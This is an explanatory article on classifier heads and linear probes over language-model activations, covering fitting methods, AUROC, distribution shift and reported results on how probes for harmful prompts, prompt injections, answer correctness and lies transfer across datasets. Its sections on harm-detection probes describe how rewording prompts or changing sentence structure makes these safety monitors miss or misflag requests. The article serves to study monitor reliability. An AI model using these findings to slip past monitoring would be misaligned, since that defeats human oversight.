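# How classifier heads and probes transfer to new data, and what retraining them recovers

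## What are a classifier head, a probe and in-domain retraining?

A classifier head is a small classifier, usually linear, that turns a neural network's internal activity into a prediction. Most networks that classify things have one as their last layer. A probe is a head that researchers add to a trained network, either to find out what its internal activity contains or to watch for certain inputs. All heads learn from labelled examples, and a head that does well on one collection of examples often does worse on another. In-domain retraining means training the head again on examples from the new collection, which often recovers much of the lost performance.

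To build a probe for harmful requests, for example, someone collects requests to a chatbot, labels each one harmful or benign, runs them through the chatbot's language model, and trains a classifier on the numbers the model computes while processing them. Probes are attractive because they need little data and computation. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, puts the requirements at a few hundred labelled examples and one matrix multiplication per input.

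### From a request to a score

A language model splits a request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The numbers at any point in this process are called activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 activations per token after every layer.

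A probe needs one vector per request, so building one requires choosing a layer and a way to reduce the vectors for many tokens to one. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) mostly takes the largest value of each coordinate across the prompt, and uses the last token alone for comparison. The model can also receive the request either raw or inside the chat template, the fixed text that marks whose turn it is. A weight vector fitted with one set of these choices may not work with another, so the choices need to be recorded with the head.

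Call the resulting vector x. A linear head has one weight for each coordinate, gathered in a vector w, and an offset b. Its score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and any score above a threshold, by default zero, counts as "harmful". With three coordinates in place of 4,096, let w = (2, −1, 0) and b = −1. A request with activations (1.5, 0.5, 7) scores 3 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe flags it. Change the 7 to −7 and the score is still 1.5, because the third weight is zero.

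In general, a head's score changes only when the activations move along its weight vector w, whose direction in activation space is called the head's direction. Tsatsos notes that activations can move at right angles to w without affecting the output, so a large change in the activations can leave a probe's scores unchanged, while a much smaller one along w can ruin them.

### The network's own head and a probe

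An image classifier typically ends in a head made of a linear layer, which scores the classes with one weight vector per class, and a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A language model ends in much the same way, but its classes are all the tokens that might come next. During training, the error at the output flows back through the head into every earlier layer, so the head and the rest of the network adapt to each other.

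A probe uses the same formula as a classifier head, softmax(Wh + b), but training it doesn't change the network. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) applied this formula to the activations h of any layer they wanted to inspect, and blocked the probe's error signal from reaching the network. Ordinary training pushes the last layer to arrange its activations so that a linear classifier can tell the classes apart. Alain and Bengio consider any such arrangement in the middle layers a by-product.

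In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) formally separates the model from the probe. An original model f learns some task from an original dataset. A probing classifier g takes the activations of f at some layer and predicts a different property, which is labelled in a probing dataset. In the running example, f is the language model, its task is to predict the next token, and the probing dataset is the set of labelled requests. The measured performance depends on f, g and both datasets, so a poor result may come from the few hundred requests collected for the probing dataset, even if nothing is wrong with the language model.

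The two kinds of head are more alike than they sound, though. Replacing a network's own head with a new linear layer, and training only that layer while everything beneath it stays frozen, is the same procedure as fitting a probe at the last layer.

### Two ways to fit a head

Logistic regression converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 becomes 0.5 and the score of 1.5 above becomes 0.82. Fitting searches for the w and b that give the correct labels the highest probability, usually with a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters here because, with 4,096 weights and a few hundred requests, many different heads can separate the training examples perfectly.

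Alain and Bengio point out that this fitting problem is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With a penalty on the squared weights, there is exactly one best head, so fitting again with the same activations and settings should give the same result. If heads fitted to two different datasets differ, then, the difference doesn't come from randomness in training.

Researchers commonly standardise each coordinate before fitting, by subtracting its mean over the training examples and dividing by its standard deviation. Tsatsos and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) both do this. Those means and deviations become part of the head, so new data is standardised with the training data's values rather than its own.

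The other common method needs no search. Average the activations of the harmful requests, average those of the benign ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The vector θ is the direction, and the projection of x onto it is the score. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a paper on medical question answering, sets the threshold at the midpoint between the two projected class means. Llorente-Saguer also rescales θ to length one, which changes the units of the score but not the order of the requests.

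The difference of means and logistic regression can give different classifiers, because the first uses only the centres of the two classes and the second uses every example. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can separate the classes better when their means are a poor guide. Suppose each request has two coordinates. The first is on average 1 higher for harmful requests, and the second has the same average in both classes. Within each class, both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, perhaps because both grow with the length of the request. The difference of means is (1, 0), which ignores the second coordinate. A better classifier uses the weights (1, −0.8), subtracting part of the second coordinate to cancel variation that the two coordinates share.

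*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a paper on how language models represent true and false statements, writes this correction as Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the classes. This gives Fisher's linear discriminant (1936). The paper also proves that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited data and equal covariance in both classes. But it treats the tilt as a drawback for anyone looking for the direction along which the network represents truth, because the tilted vector points elsewhere. The tilt also helps only while the two coordinates remain positively correlated. In its experiments, the paper applies the correction only when the test data come from the training distribution.

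### Accuracy, AUROC and class separation

Accuracy is the share of requests whose scores fall on the correct side of the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random benign one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Class separation, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two classes' mean scores in units of their common standard deviation.

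If the scores in each class follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, AUROC and d′ carry the same information. Tsatsos gives the derivation. Draw one harmful and one benign request and subtract their scores. The difference follows a bell curve too, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances add. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, which comes to

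AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. For d′ = 2 that is Φ(1.41), or about 0.92. A d′ of 1 gives 0.76 and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98, so AUROC is a compressed scale near the top: the step from 2 to 3 adds only 0.06. In the two-coordinate case above, the plain difference of means has a d′ of 1 and the corrected direction a d′ of 1.67, or AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.88. The formula also runs backwards, as d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). When the scores are not bell-shaped, the d′ it returns is only AUROC in other units.

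AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while accuracy also depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose benign requests score around −1 and harmful ones around +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, so that d′ = 2. A threshold at zero classifies 84% of each class correctly. Now suppose that every score drops by 2 on new data. The order is unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.92, but the probe catches only 16% of the harmful requests, and accuracy on a balanced set falls to 58%. Moving the threshold to −2 restores the 84% without changing w. Accuracy can therefore fall just because the threshold is in the wrong place, whereas a fall in AUROC means that the scores separate harmful from benign requests less well.

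A probe with a good AUROC can still be a bad monitor. Most requests to a chatbot are benign, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Llorente-Saguer therefore also reports the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches when it raises a false alarm on 1% of benign ones. If the scores for harmful and benign prompts form two bell curves with d′ = 2, the AUROC is 0.92, but the probe catches only 37% of harmful prompts at that false-alarm rate.

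### Source data, target data and three kinds of shift

The source data are the examples a head was trained on, and the target data are examples from a different distribution that the head is later applied to. A transferred head is one that is applied to the target data unchanged. The natural comparison is an in-domain head, which is trained and tested on separate examples from the same distribution.

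Sometimes the source and target data differ only in their inputs. The source data might be short questions in English, and the target data long messages with pasted code. Each request would get the same label in either collection, but the proportions of different kinds of request differ. Statisticians call this covariate shift and define it by a constant p(y|x), the probability of a label given the input, as *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) does. Even if p(y|x) is constant when x is the request, it may not be constant when x is the activations the head receives. If the chosen layer has discarded whatever distinguishes two requests with different labels, both produce the same activations. The relation between activations and labels can then change with the mix of requests, even though each request keeps its label.

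The class frequencies can also change. Half the requests in a training set might be harmful, compared with one in a hundred in deployment. If the requests within each class stay the same, AUROC does not change, since it always compares one request from each class. However, for the probe with d′ = 2 and a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of flagged requests that are harmful falls from 97% in the balanced set to 27% in deployment.

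Surface cues are features that correlate with the label in one dataset but are not the property the head is meant to detect. Llorente-Saguer found that the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, all end in a full stop, while most of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca, a common source of benign prompts, do not. A classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly by punctuation alone, so he strips the final punctuation from every prompt. Vocabulary cues are harder to remove. The word "kill" may be a good sign of harm in one dataset but worthless in XSTest, a test set that deliberately pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?".

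The correlation between a cue and a label can even reverse in new data. *The Geometry of Truth* gives the example of statements that place cities in countries. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and in plain statements close association goes with truth. In statements negated with "not", it goes with falsehood. A head trained on the plain statements that relied on association alone would rank the negated ones backwards, with an AUROC below 0.5.

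A new dataset usually brings several of these changes at once, and it may also define the label differently. XSTest labels a prompt unsafe if a well-calibrated model should refuse it in most applications, while OR-Bench, another public dataset, uses its own moderation procedure to label prompts. A head trained on OR-Bench therefore learns that dataset's definition of harm along with its other characteristics.

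### What "retraining" can mean

The whole classifier is v·g(x), where g is the network up to the chosen layer and v is the head. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) use this notation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* to distinguish two operations that are both called retraining.

Refitting keeps g fixed and trains a new v. For the harmful-request probe, this means running newly labelled requests through the same language model, recording the activations and fitting w and b again. The activations for any given request don't change, so any improvement comes from the new head weighting them differently. Kumar and colleagues call this "linear probing", but note in a footnote that "probing" more commonly refers to interpretability work.

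Rosenfeld and colleagues freeze a network trained on several source domains, then fit a new last layer on data that includes samples from the target domain. They compare the result with a network that had those samples throughout its training, testing both on other samples from the target domain. They call this use of target samples "cheating" because their problem setting assumes that nobody has target examples at training time. They fit the new head on source and target data together, while a stricter refit would use target data alone. Such details affect the recovered share, which is the fraction of the lost performance that refitting restores.

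Fine-tuning trains v and g together by gradient descent, starting from the existing network, so the same request then produces different activations. If performance on the target data improves, we can't tell from the gain alone whether the old activations already held the necessary information or the network had to learn it. Any other probe on that network also receives activations it wasn't fitted to.

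The network also often changes for reasons unrelated to the head. A developer may turn a base model into a chat assistant, or distil it, which means training it on text that a stronger model wrote. Whoever runs the harmful-request probe can then apply the old w and b to the new model, or fit new ones to its activations. People also call this refitting "retraining the probe", even when the requests haven't changed. Tsatsos compares the two options on identical prompts, so the text stays the same while the activations change.

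## How much performance does a head lose on data from another source?

A head can lose almost no performance on data from another source or drop to chance, and the same head can do either depending on the dataset. Researchers usually measure the loss in one of two ways. The first is to train a head on a single dataset and test it on others. The second is leave-one-dataset-out testing, where they pool many datasets, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset.

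### Malicious prompts from 29 datasets

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on probes that detect malicious prompts. They drew 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. The malicious prompts, about a third of the total, include harmful requests, scams, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that processes it). The rest are ordinary text such as coding tasks, emails and customer-support chats. The probes use activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

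When the training and test prompts come from the same mixture of datasets, a linear probe on the last token of the user's message has an AUROC of 0.998. On datasets left out of training, it averages 0.814. David and colleagues compared five designs, and the best, an attention probe that learns how much weight to give each token, averages 0.918 on the left-out datasets. These averages cover only seven datasets, because the other 22 contain only malicious or only benign prompts and AUROC can't be calculated without both. Across the seven, the linear probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.164.

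Accuracy at a fixed threshold is available for all 29 datasets. For the linear probe it falls from above 99% to 77.5%, but that average hides nearly everything of interest:

| Dataset left out | Contents | Linear probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | benign instructions | 99.5% |
| SafeGuard | prompt injections and benign prompts | 97.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 96.0% |
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 43.0% |
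| AgentDojo | prompt injections, 1% benign | 21.7% |
| xLAM | benign tool use | 7.3% |
| APIGen-MT | benign tool use over several turns | 0.4% |

The probe catches 96% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. On APIGen-MT, it flags nearly every harmless conversation as malicious. Changing the probe's design can improve results on one dataset and worsen them on another. The attention probe classifies 99.5% of xLAM correctly, compared with 7.3% for the linear probe, but it catches only 56% of the malicious tool calls in InjecAgent, while the linear probe catches all of them. David and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on which dataset they leave out of training than on the probe's design.

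The comparison with 0.998 probably makes the loss look bigger than it is. About 73% of the prompts come from datasets in which every prompt has the same label. A probe that could only recognise which dataset a prompt came from would get most of the labels right in the mixed test, but that would not help on a dataset it has never seen. Telling malicious from benign prompts within SafeGuard is also harder than telling HarmBench from Alpaca. A fairer reference point for each of the seven datasets would be an in-domain head, trained on that dataset alone.

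### Language proficiency in nine collections of essays

Scoring learners' essays raises the same difficulty. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to predict the proficiency level of 6,049 texts from nine corpora in seven languages. The levels run from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced) on the scale used in European language courses. The probes took their input from seven embedding models, networks that turn a text into a vector, with between 0.3 and 8 billion parameters.

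The measure here is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 when all the predicted levels match the human ones and 0 when they agree no better than chance. It weights each error by the square of its size, so mistaking an A1 text for B2, three levels up, counts nine times as much as mistaking it for A2.

Averaged over all models, layers and types of probe, QWK falls by about 35%, from 0.587 when the test texts come from the same nine corpora as the training texts to 0.379 when the test corpus is new. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also trained a classifier on only three surface measures, which were essay length, average sentence length and average word length. Its QWK falls from 0.446 to 0.336. The advantage the probes get from embeddings therefore shrinks from 0.141 to 0.043 on a new corpus.

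Some of the fall from 0.587 comes from the change of test. Nearly all the Italian texts are A2 or B1, while three quarters of the essays in one of the English corpora are B2 or above, so a method can guess the level well in the mixed test just by recognising the corpus. The left-out test depends only on differences between learners within one corpus, and there may be few of them. This would lower the score of any method, so the shrinking lead over the baseline is better evidence of poor transfer than the fall itself.

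Essay-scoring probes sometimes transfer better than this. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan cite probes by Chi and colleagues (2026) that reached a QWK of about 0.67 in cross-validation across essay topics. But those essays all came from similar groups of American students, so the language, exam and grading system stayed the same when the topic changed.

### Whether an answer is correct

Another use of probes is to predict, from a model's activations while it answers a question, whether the answer is right. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input to such probes on seven datasets, with roughly 1,000 questions from each. Three datasets ask for short answers, two for yes or no, and two for a choice among options. This makes it possible to separate a change of dataset from a change of answer format. Three of the 19 inputs show how different the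 results can be:

| What the linear probe reads | In-domain AUROC | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The in-domain column averages five language models and the other two cover only Qwen-3-8B, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little. The lookback ratio records, for each attention head, how much attention goes to the question compared with the answer written so far. A probe on these ratios works about as well on another dataset with the same format, but drops almost to chance when the format changes. Internal variance is a set of three numbers: two measures of how much the activations differ between layers, and the average uncertainty of the next-token prediction. It scores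 lower than the lookback ratio in-domain, but loses almost no performance on the other datasets.

Srey and colleagues also trained a probe on 256 factual claims from biographies that Qwen-3-8B had written. Its AUROC was 0.782 on other claims from that collection, but averaged 0.620 on eight further sets of claims about books, cities, films and other subjects. One of the eight was another set of biographies, generated with a slightly different prompt, and the probe only reached 0.647 on it. The labels differed as well as the text, because a language model had checked the claims in the first set against reference evidence but judged the others without any. The average entropy of Qwen-3-8B's next-token predictions, which needs no labels or training, scored 0.682 over the same eight sets.

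Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, give similar results. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, fitted probes to the activations at the point where the reasoning ends. They used 256 labelled responses from one benchmark to fit each probe and another 256 to choose its settings, then applied it unchanged to three other benchmarks. The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, which both cover many academic subjects, Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, and TriviaQA. The figures below are average AUROCs:

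| Network | Linear probe, in-domain | Linear probe, transferred | Length of response alone | Difference of means, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.810 | 0.649 | 0.701 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 0.792 | 0.659 | 0.677 | 0.687 |
| Magistral 1.1 | 0.754 | 0.616 | 0.678 | 0.686 |

The table includes length because wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning. The median length of the reasoning was 1.3 to 4.8 times as great for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. On all three networks, the transferred linear probe predicts errors less well than the token count does.

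The probes may therefore have mostly learned to measure response length, and may have lost performance because length means something different on each benchmark. To test this, Braun and colleagues sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length, calculated AUROC within each group and averaged the results. On Gemma 4, the linear probe's AUROC then fell from 0.771 in-domain to 0.591 transferred, a slightly larger loss than before. The loss on Qwen3.5 was also slightly larger, at 0.140, while on Magistral it shrank from 0.138 to 0.085. Length therefore explains some of the loss on Magistral, but not the loss on the other two networks.

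### Where heads transfer well

The averages in these studies include some cases with little or no loss. On Gemma 4, a linear probe that Braun and colleagues trained on SuperGPQA had an AUROC of 0.836 on Omni-MATH, compared with 0.837 for the in-domain probe. The same probe scored 0.490 on TriviaQA, which is no better than guessing. Some of the left-out datasets in the malicious-prompt experiment were also easy. The linear probe classified at least 98% of the prompts correctly in each of the three collections of Python tasks, but its training data included the other two collections each time, so the left-out one was hardly new.

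Srey and colleagues found a few probes that did better on other datasets than on their own, but they warn against taking this as a benefit of the shift. Training a probe on a single number mostly determines whether a high value means a right or a wrong answer. If the relation is weak, a small training set can give the wrong sign, which reverses the ranking. They found that some probes trained on different sources ranked the same target answers in roughly opposite orders. A probe from another dataset may therefore score well only because it happened to get the right sign.

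Even a perfect score can be limited evidence of transfer. One lie probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for every combination of training and test domain, but its test statements shared a template and covered only a few facts. Prompts about the same fact are not independent tests, because the probe may classify them all correctly, or all incorrectly, for the same reason. The shared template is a bigger problem, because any cue in the wording that goes with lies can carry over perfectly between domains. The result is good evidence that the probe still works when the subject changes under those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the probe would detect a lie told in different words or in the middle of a conversation.

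### Lost ranking and misplaced thresholds

Some of the accuracy lost in transfer may come from a misplaced threshold rather than from the head ranking examples less accurately. In Tsatsos's experiments, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

If we assume that the scores of harmful prompts follow a bell curve with the same spread in both datasets, we can convert these detection rates into a shift in scores. A threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts is 1.28 standard deviations below their mean score. One that catches 34% or 19% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts is 0.41 or 0.88 standard deviations above theirs. The OR-Bench prompts would then score between 1.7 and 2.2 standard deviations lower on average than the XSTest prompts.

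Whether a new threshold can repair this depends on how the benign prompts' scores changed. If they dropped by the same amount as the toxic prompts' scores, lowering the threshold by that amount fully repairs the loss. If the benign scores stayed the same and the classes were originally 3 standard deviations apart, a drop of 2 standard deviations in the toxic scores leaves the classes 1 apart and reduces AUROC from 0.98 to 0.76. Lowering the threshold would then still catch more toxic prompts, but it would also flag many more benign ones. The share of toxic prompts caught is not enough to tell which case applies. Where the two datasets' definitions of harm conflict, no threshold can make a head agree with both.

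In the malicious-prompt experiment, David and colleagues also tested the probe with new thresholds. For each of the seven left-out datasets that contain both classes, they reset the threshold so that the probe raised a false alarm on 1% of that dataset's benign prompts. At this false-alarm rate, the linear probe catches 97.4% of malicious prompts when training and test prompts come from the same mixture, but an average of 38.9% on the left-out datasets. It catches 93.5% in SafeGuard and 82.4% in a jailbreak dataset, but only 14.4% in Qualifire, another collection of prompt injections, and 0.5% in AgentDojo. The AgentDojo figure is uncertain because that dataset has only about 50 benign prompts for setting the threshold. The other results still show that much of the loss comes from the probe ranking malicious prompts above benign ones less reliably, which moving the threshold can't fix.

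Setting a new threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate requires only benign examples from the target data, which are usually easier to find than harmful ones. It takes a fair number of them, because with 300 benign prompts, a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the three that score highest. Without harmful examples, though, there is no way to tell what the new threshold will miss. For APIGen-MT, a higher threshold would stop the false alarms on harmless tool use, but the dataset has no malicious prompts to test how many more the head would then miss.

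The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.918 when David and colleagues ranked prompts within each left-out dataset, but its AUROC fell to 0.810 when they ranked prompts from all seven datasets together. Benign prompts from one dataset can score higher than malicious prompts from another, so each dataset needs its own threshold. That's hard to arrange when a monitor receives a mix of prompts that aren't labelled by source. Some of the mismatch may also come from training a separate probe for each left-out dataset, since separately trained probes don't necessarily score on the same scale.

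### What predicts the size of the loss

Heads generally lose more performance when the form of the data changes than when the topic changes. In the comparison by Srey and colleagues, most of the strong probes lost little on a new dataset with the same answer format but a lot on one with a different format. In the essay results, transfer across topics within one student population also went much better than transfer across languages and exams. But two datasets can share a label such as "harmful requests" and still differ in ways that affect transfer, as AdvBench and HarmBench do.

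The loss can also depend on the direction of transfer, so a symmetric measure of similarity between two datasets is not enough to predict it. On Qwen3.5, Braun and colleagues' linear probe trained on Omni-MATH scored 0.837 on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the in-domain probe's 0.825. A probe trained on MMLU-Pro scored 0.531 on Omni-MATH.

Simpler heads often lose less performance in transfer, but the evidence is mixed. The difference-of-means probe lost 0.014 to 0.041 AUROC, while the logistic regression probe lost 0.134 to 0.161. On all three networks, the difference-of-means probe was worse in-domain but better after transfer. Srey and colleagues likewise found that replacing their linear probes with larger neural networks generally made transfer worse. However, the attention probe had the highest average AUROC of the five designs on left-out prompt datasets, and on the largest Qwen3 embedding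 model, a small neural network predicted proficiency on new corpora better than linear regression did (0.512 against 0.377, each at its best layer).

Training on 28 datasets was not enough to prevent the failures on tool use. When xLAM was left out of training, the linear probe flagged 93% of xLAM's harmless prompts, even though the training data included APIGen-MT, another tool-use dataset.

A larger network doesn't reliably help either. The best proficiency score on new corpora, 0.520, came from an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters, slightly ahead of the best score from the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. That model's linear probe had scored only 0.640 in the mixed test, where the best probe scored 0.740, so choosing a probe by in-domain performance would have excluded the one that transferred best.

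## Why does a head that works on one dataset fail on another?

A head learns to use anything in the activations that predicts the label in its training data, whether or not it predicts the label elsewhere. The head can therefore perform much worse on new data even if the network represents the right property in exactly the same way on both datasets.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a network's activations contain two features that help detect harmful requests. The first measures how harmful a request is. The second is a surface cue, such as the number of violent words. In the source data, both features average +1 for harmful requests and −1 for benign ones. Within each class, both have a standard deviation of 1 and vary independently.

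The difference of means is (2, 2). Because the two features are equally noisy and uncorrelated within each class, Fisher's correction leaves this direction alone, and logistic regression finds it too, given enough data. The length of the vector doesn't affect the ranking, so let w = (1, 1). The head's score is then x₁ + x₂, which averages +2 for harmful requests and −2 for benign ones. The noise variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2:

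d′ = 4/√2 = 2.83

AUROC = Φ(2.83/√2) = Φ(2) = 0.977

In some target data, violent words may be unrelated to harm, perhaps because many of the benign requests are about video games. The second feature then averages 0 in both classes but is as noisy as before. The head's mean scores are now +1 and −1, which are 2 apart, and the standard deviation is still √2, so d′ is 1.41 and the AUROC is Φ(1) = 0.841.

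A head refitted on the target data gives the second feature no weight. The two classes' mean scores are still 2 apart, but the standard deviation within each class is only 1, so d′ is 2 and AUROC is Φ(1.41) = 0.921. The improvement comes entirely from ignoring a noisy feature. Refitting can't bring AUROC back to 0.977, because the target data contain less information about the label than the source data did.

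The cue can also reverse, so that the second feature averages −1 for harmful requests and +1 for benign ones. The transferred head adds the two features, so their class differences cancel, leaving a mean score of 0 in both classes and an AUROC of 0.5. Refitting the head changes the weights to (1, −1), which returns the mean scores to +2 and −2 and AUROC to 0.977.

| Second feature in the target data | Transferred head | Refitted head |
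|---|---|---|
| Same as in the source data | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Unrelated to the label | 0.841 | 0.921 |
| Reversed | 0.500 | 0.977 |

The harm feature is the same in every row, so a head that used it alone would have an AUROC of 0.921 on all of these datasets, including the source data. But anyone choosing a head by its performance on the source data would pick the one that scores 0.977 there.

### Surface cues in harmful prompts

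Researchers can't directly read off which features a head in a real network depends on, but they can change the prompts and see how its predictions change. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *False Sense of Security*, using probes for malicious prompts on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe is a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as possible between the two classes, and it takes the last layer's activations at the last token as input. The benign training prompts came from Alpaca, and the malicious ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

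On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, every probe was at least 98.8% accurate. Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on three other datasets. Here are the percentages of correct predictions for three of the networks:

| Network | Malicious training prompts | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
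| Llama-3.1 (8B) | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 87.6 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

These accuracies aren't directly comparable because the first test mixes benign and malicious prompts, while Dolly contains only benign prompts and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious ones. A probe that called everything benign would score 100% on Dolly and 0% on the other two. So a fall from 99.4% to 0.0% doesn't mean that the probe ranks benign prompts as more malicious than malicious ones, and 94.8% on Dolly doesn't show that the probe works if it hardly ever flags anything.

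Nine of the fourteen probes (one for each combination of seven networks and two sets of malicious prompts) flag a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. The Gemma probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions, for example, flags 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. The Llama probe in the first row still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones a little, flagging 29.0% of HarmBench and 14.0% of Dolly. A misplaced threshold can't be the whole problem, because if all the scores had dropped by the same amount, we would still expect the probes to flag harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

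Training on only two datasets probably made this worse. The first Llama probe caught 41.7% of AdvBench, while the linear probe that David and colleagues trained on 28 datasets, using the last layer of the same network, caught 96%.

To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues first trained a naive Bayes classifier, which has no access to a neural network. It counts how often words and short word sequences occur in each class and combines those frequencies into a prediction. Its accuracy on the original datasets was between 84% and 100%, and usually above 95%. Because word counts are nearly enough to pass the in-domain test, passing it is weak evidence that a probe detects harm. This doesn't show that the probes use word counts, since a probe that did detect harm would also pass.

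The rewriting experiments are more direct. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The rewritten prompts are all harmless, but the probes still flagged most of them. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts to change their sentence structure, and the probes mostly stopped flagging them. These are the percentages classified correctly when AdvBench supplied the malicious prompts and Alpaca the benign ones:

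| Network | Original test | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The middle column is good evidence that sentence structure heavily influences the probes, as we would expect from the two-feature example. The training data contained hardly any harmless requests phrased like AdvBench prompts, so training did little to separate phrasing from harm.

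The last column is harder to interpret because all its prompts are harmless too. Wang and colleagues take the recovery as a sign that the probes can identify benign content once the misleading structure is gone. But these probes also classify most unfamiliar malicious prompts as benign, so they might classify any paraphrase that way. Paraphrasing the original harmful prompts would have tested this. If the probes stopped flagging those as well, they would be responding almost entirely to structure.

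Individual words also affect the probes, which flag 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, innocent questions that contain alarming words. Changing the classifier made little difference. Logistic regression and a small neural network also reached 99% in-domain on Gemma 3 (4B) but classified only about 23% to 30% of the structure-preserving rewrites correctly.

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether each prompt was safe. The models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts correctly in each of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. They can evidently identify HarmBench prompts as harmful, even though the probes on their activations miss most of them. This result doesn't show whether the information is already in the last token's activations when the model isn't asked about safety. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask the models about the rewritten prompts,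 on which the probes did badly.

### When heads from different datasets point in different directions

A head may fail on new data because the network represents the property differently there. Researchers can test this by training a head on each dataset and comparing the two heads' weight vectors. They usually measure cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

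*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compares the directions of probes that predict whether a model has answered a question correctly. The probes were trained on seven datasets: three of general-knowledge questions, two of mathematics, one of biology and one of reading comprehension. On Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two of the general-knowledge datasets, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well between the two datasets. Across all pairs, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer performance, so it accounts for about 35% of the variation.

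A second comparison used a penalty that sets most of a probe's weights to exactly zero. Performance stayed about the same, but probes for different tasks then used largely different coordinates, with most pairs sharing less than 15% of them. This low overlap doesn't establish that the tasks rely on separate mechanisms. When several coordinates carry similar information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two probes can measure much the same thing through different coordinates.

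Azizian and colleagues conclude that language models have several irreconcilable "geometries of truth". The two-feature example shows why weight vectors at right angles don't establish this. The source head (1, 1) and the head for the reversed data (1, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0, and each has an AUROC of 0.5 on the other's dataset, no better than chance. Yet both datasets contain the same harm feature, and a head with weights (1, 0) would have an AUROC of 0.921 on each.

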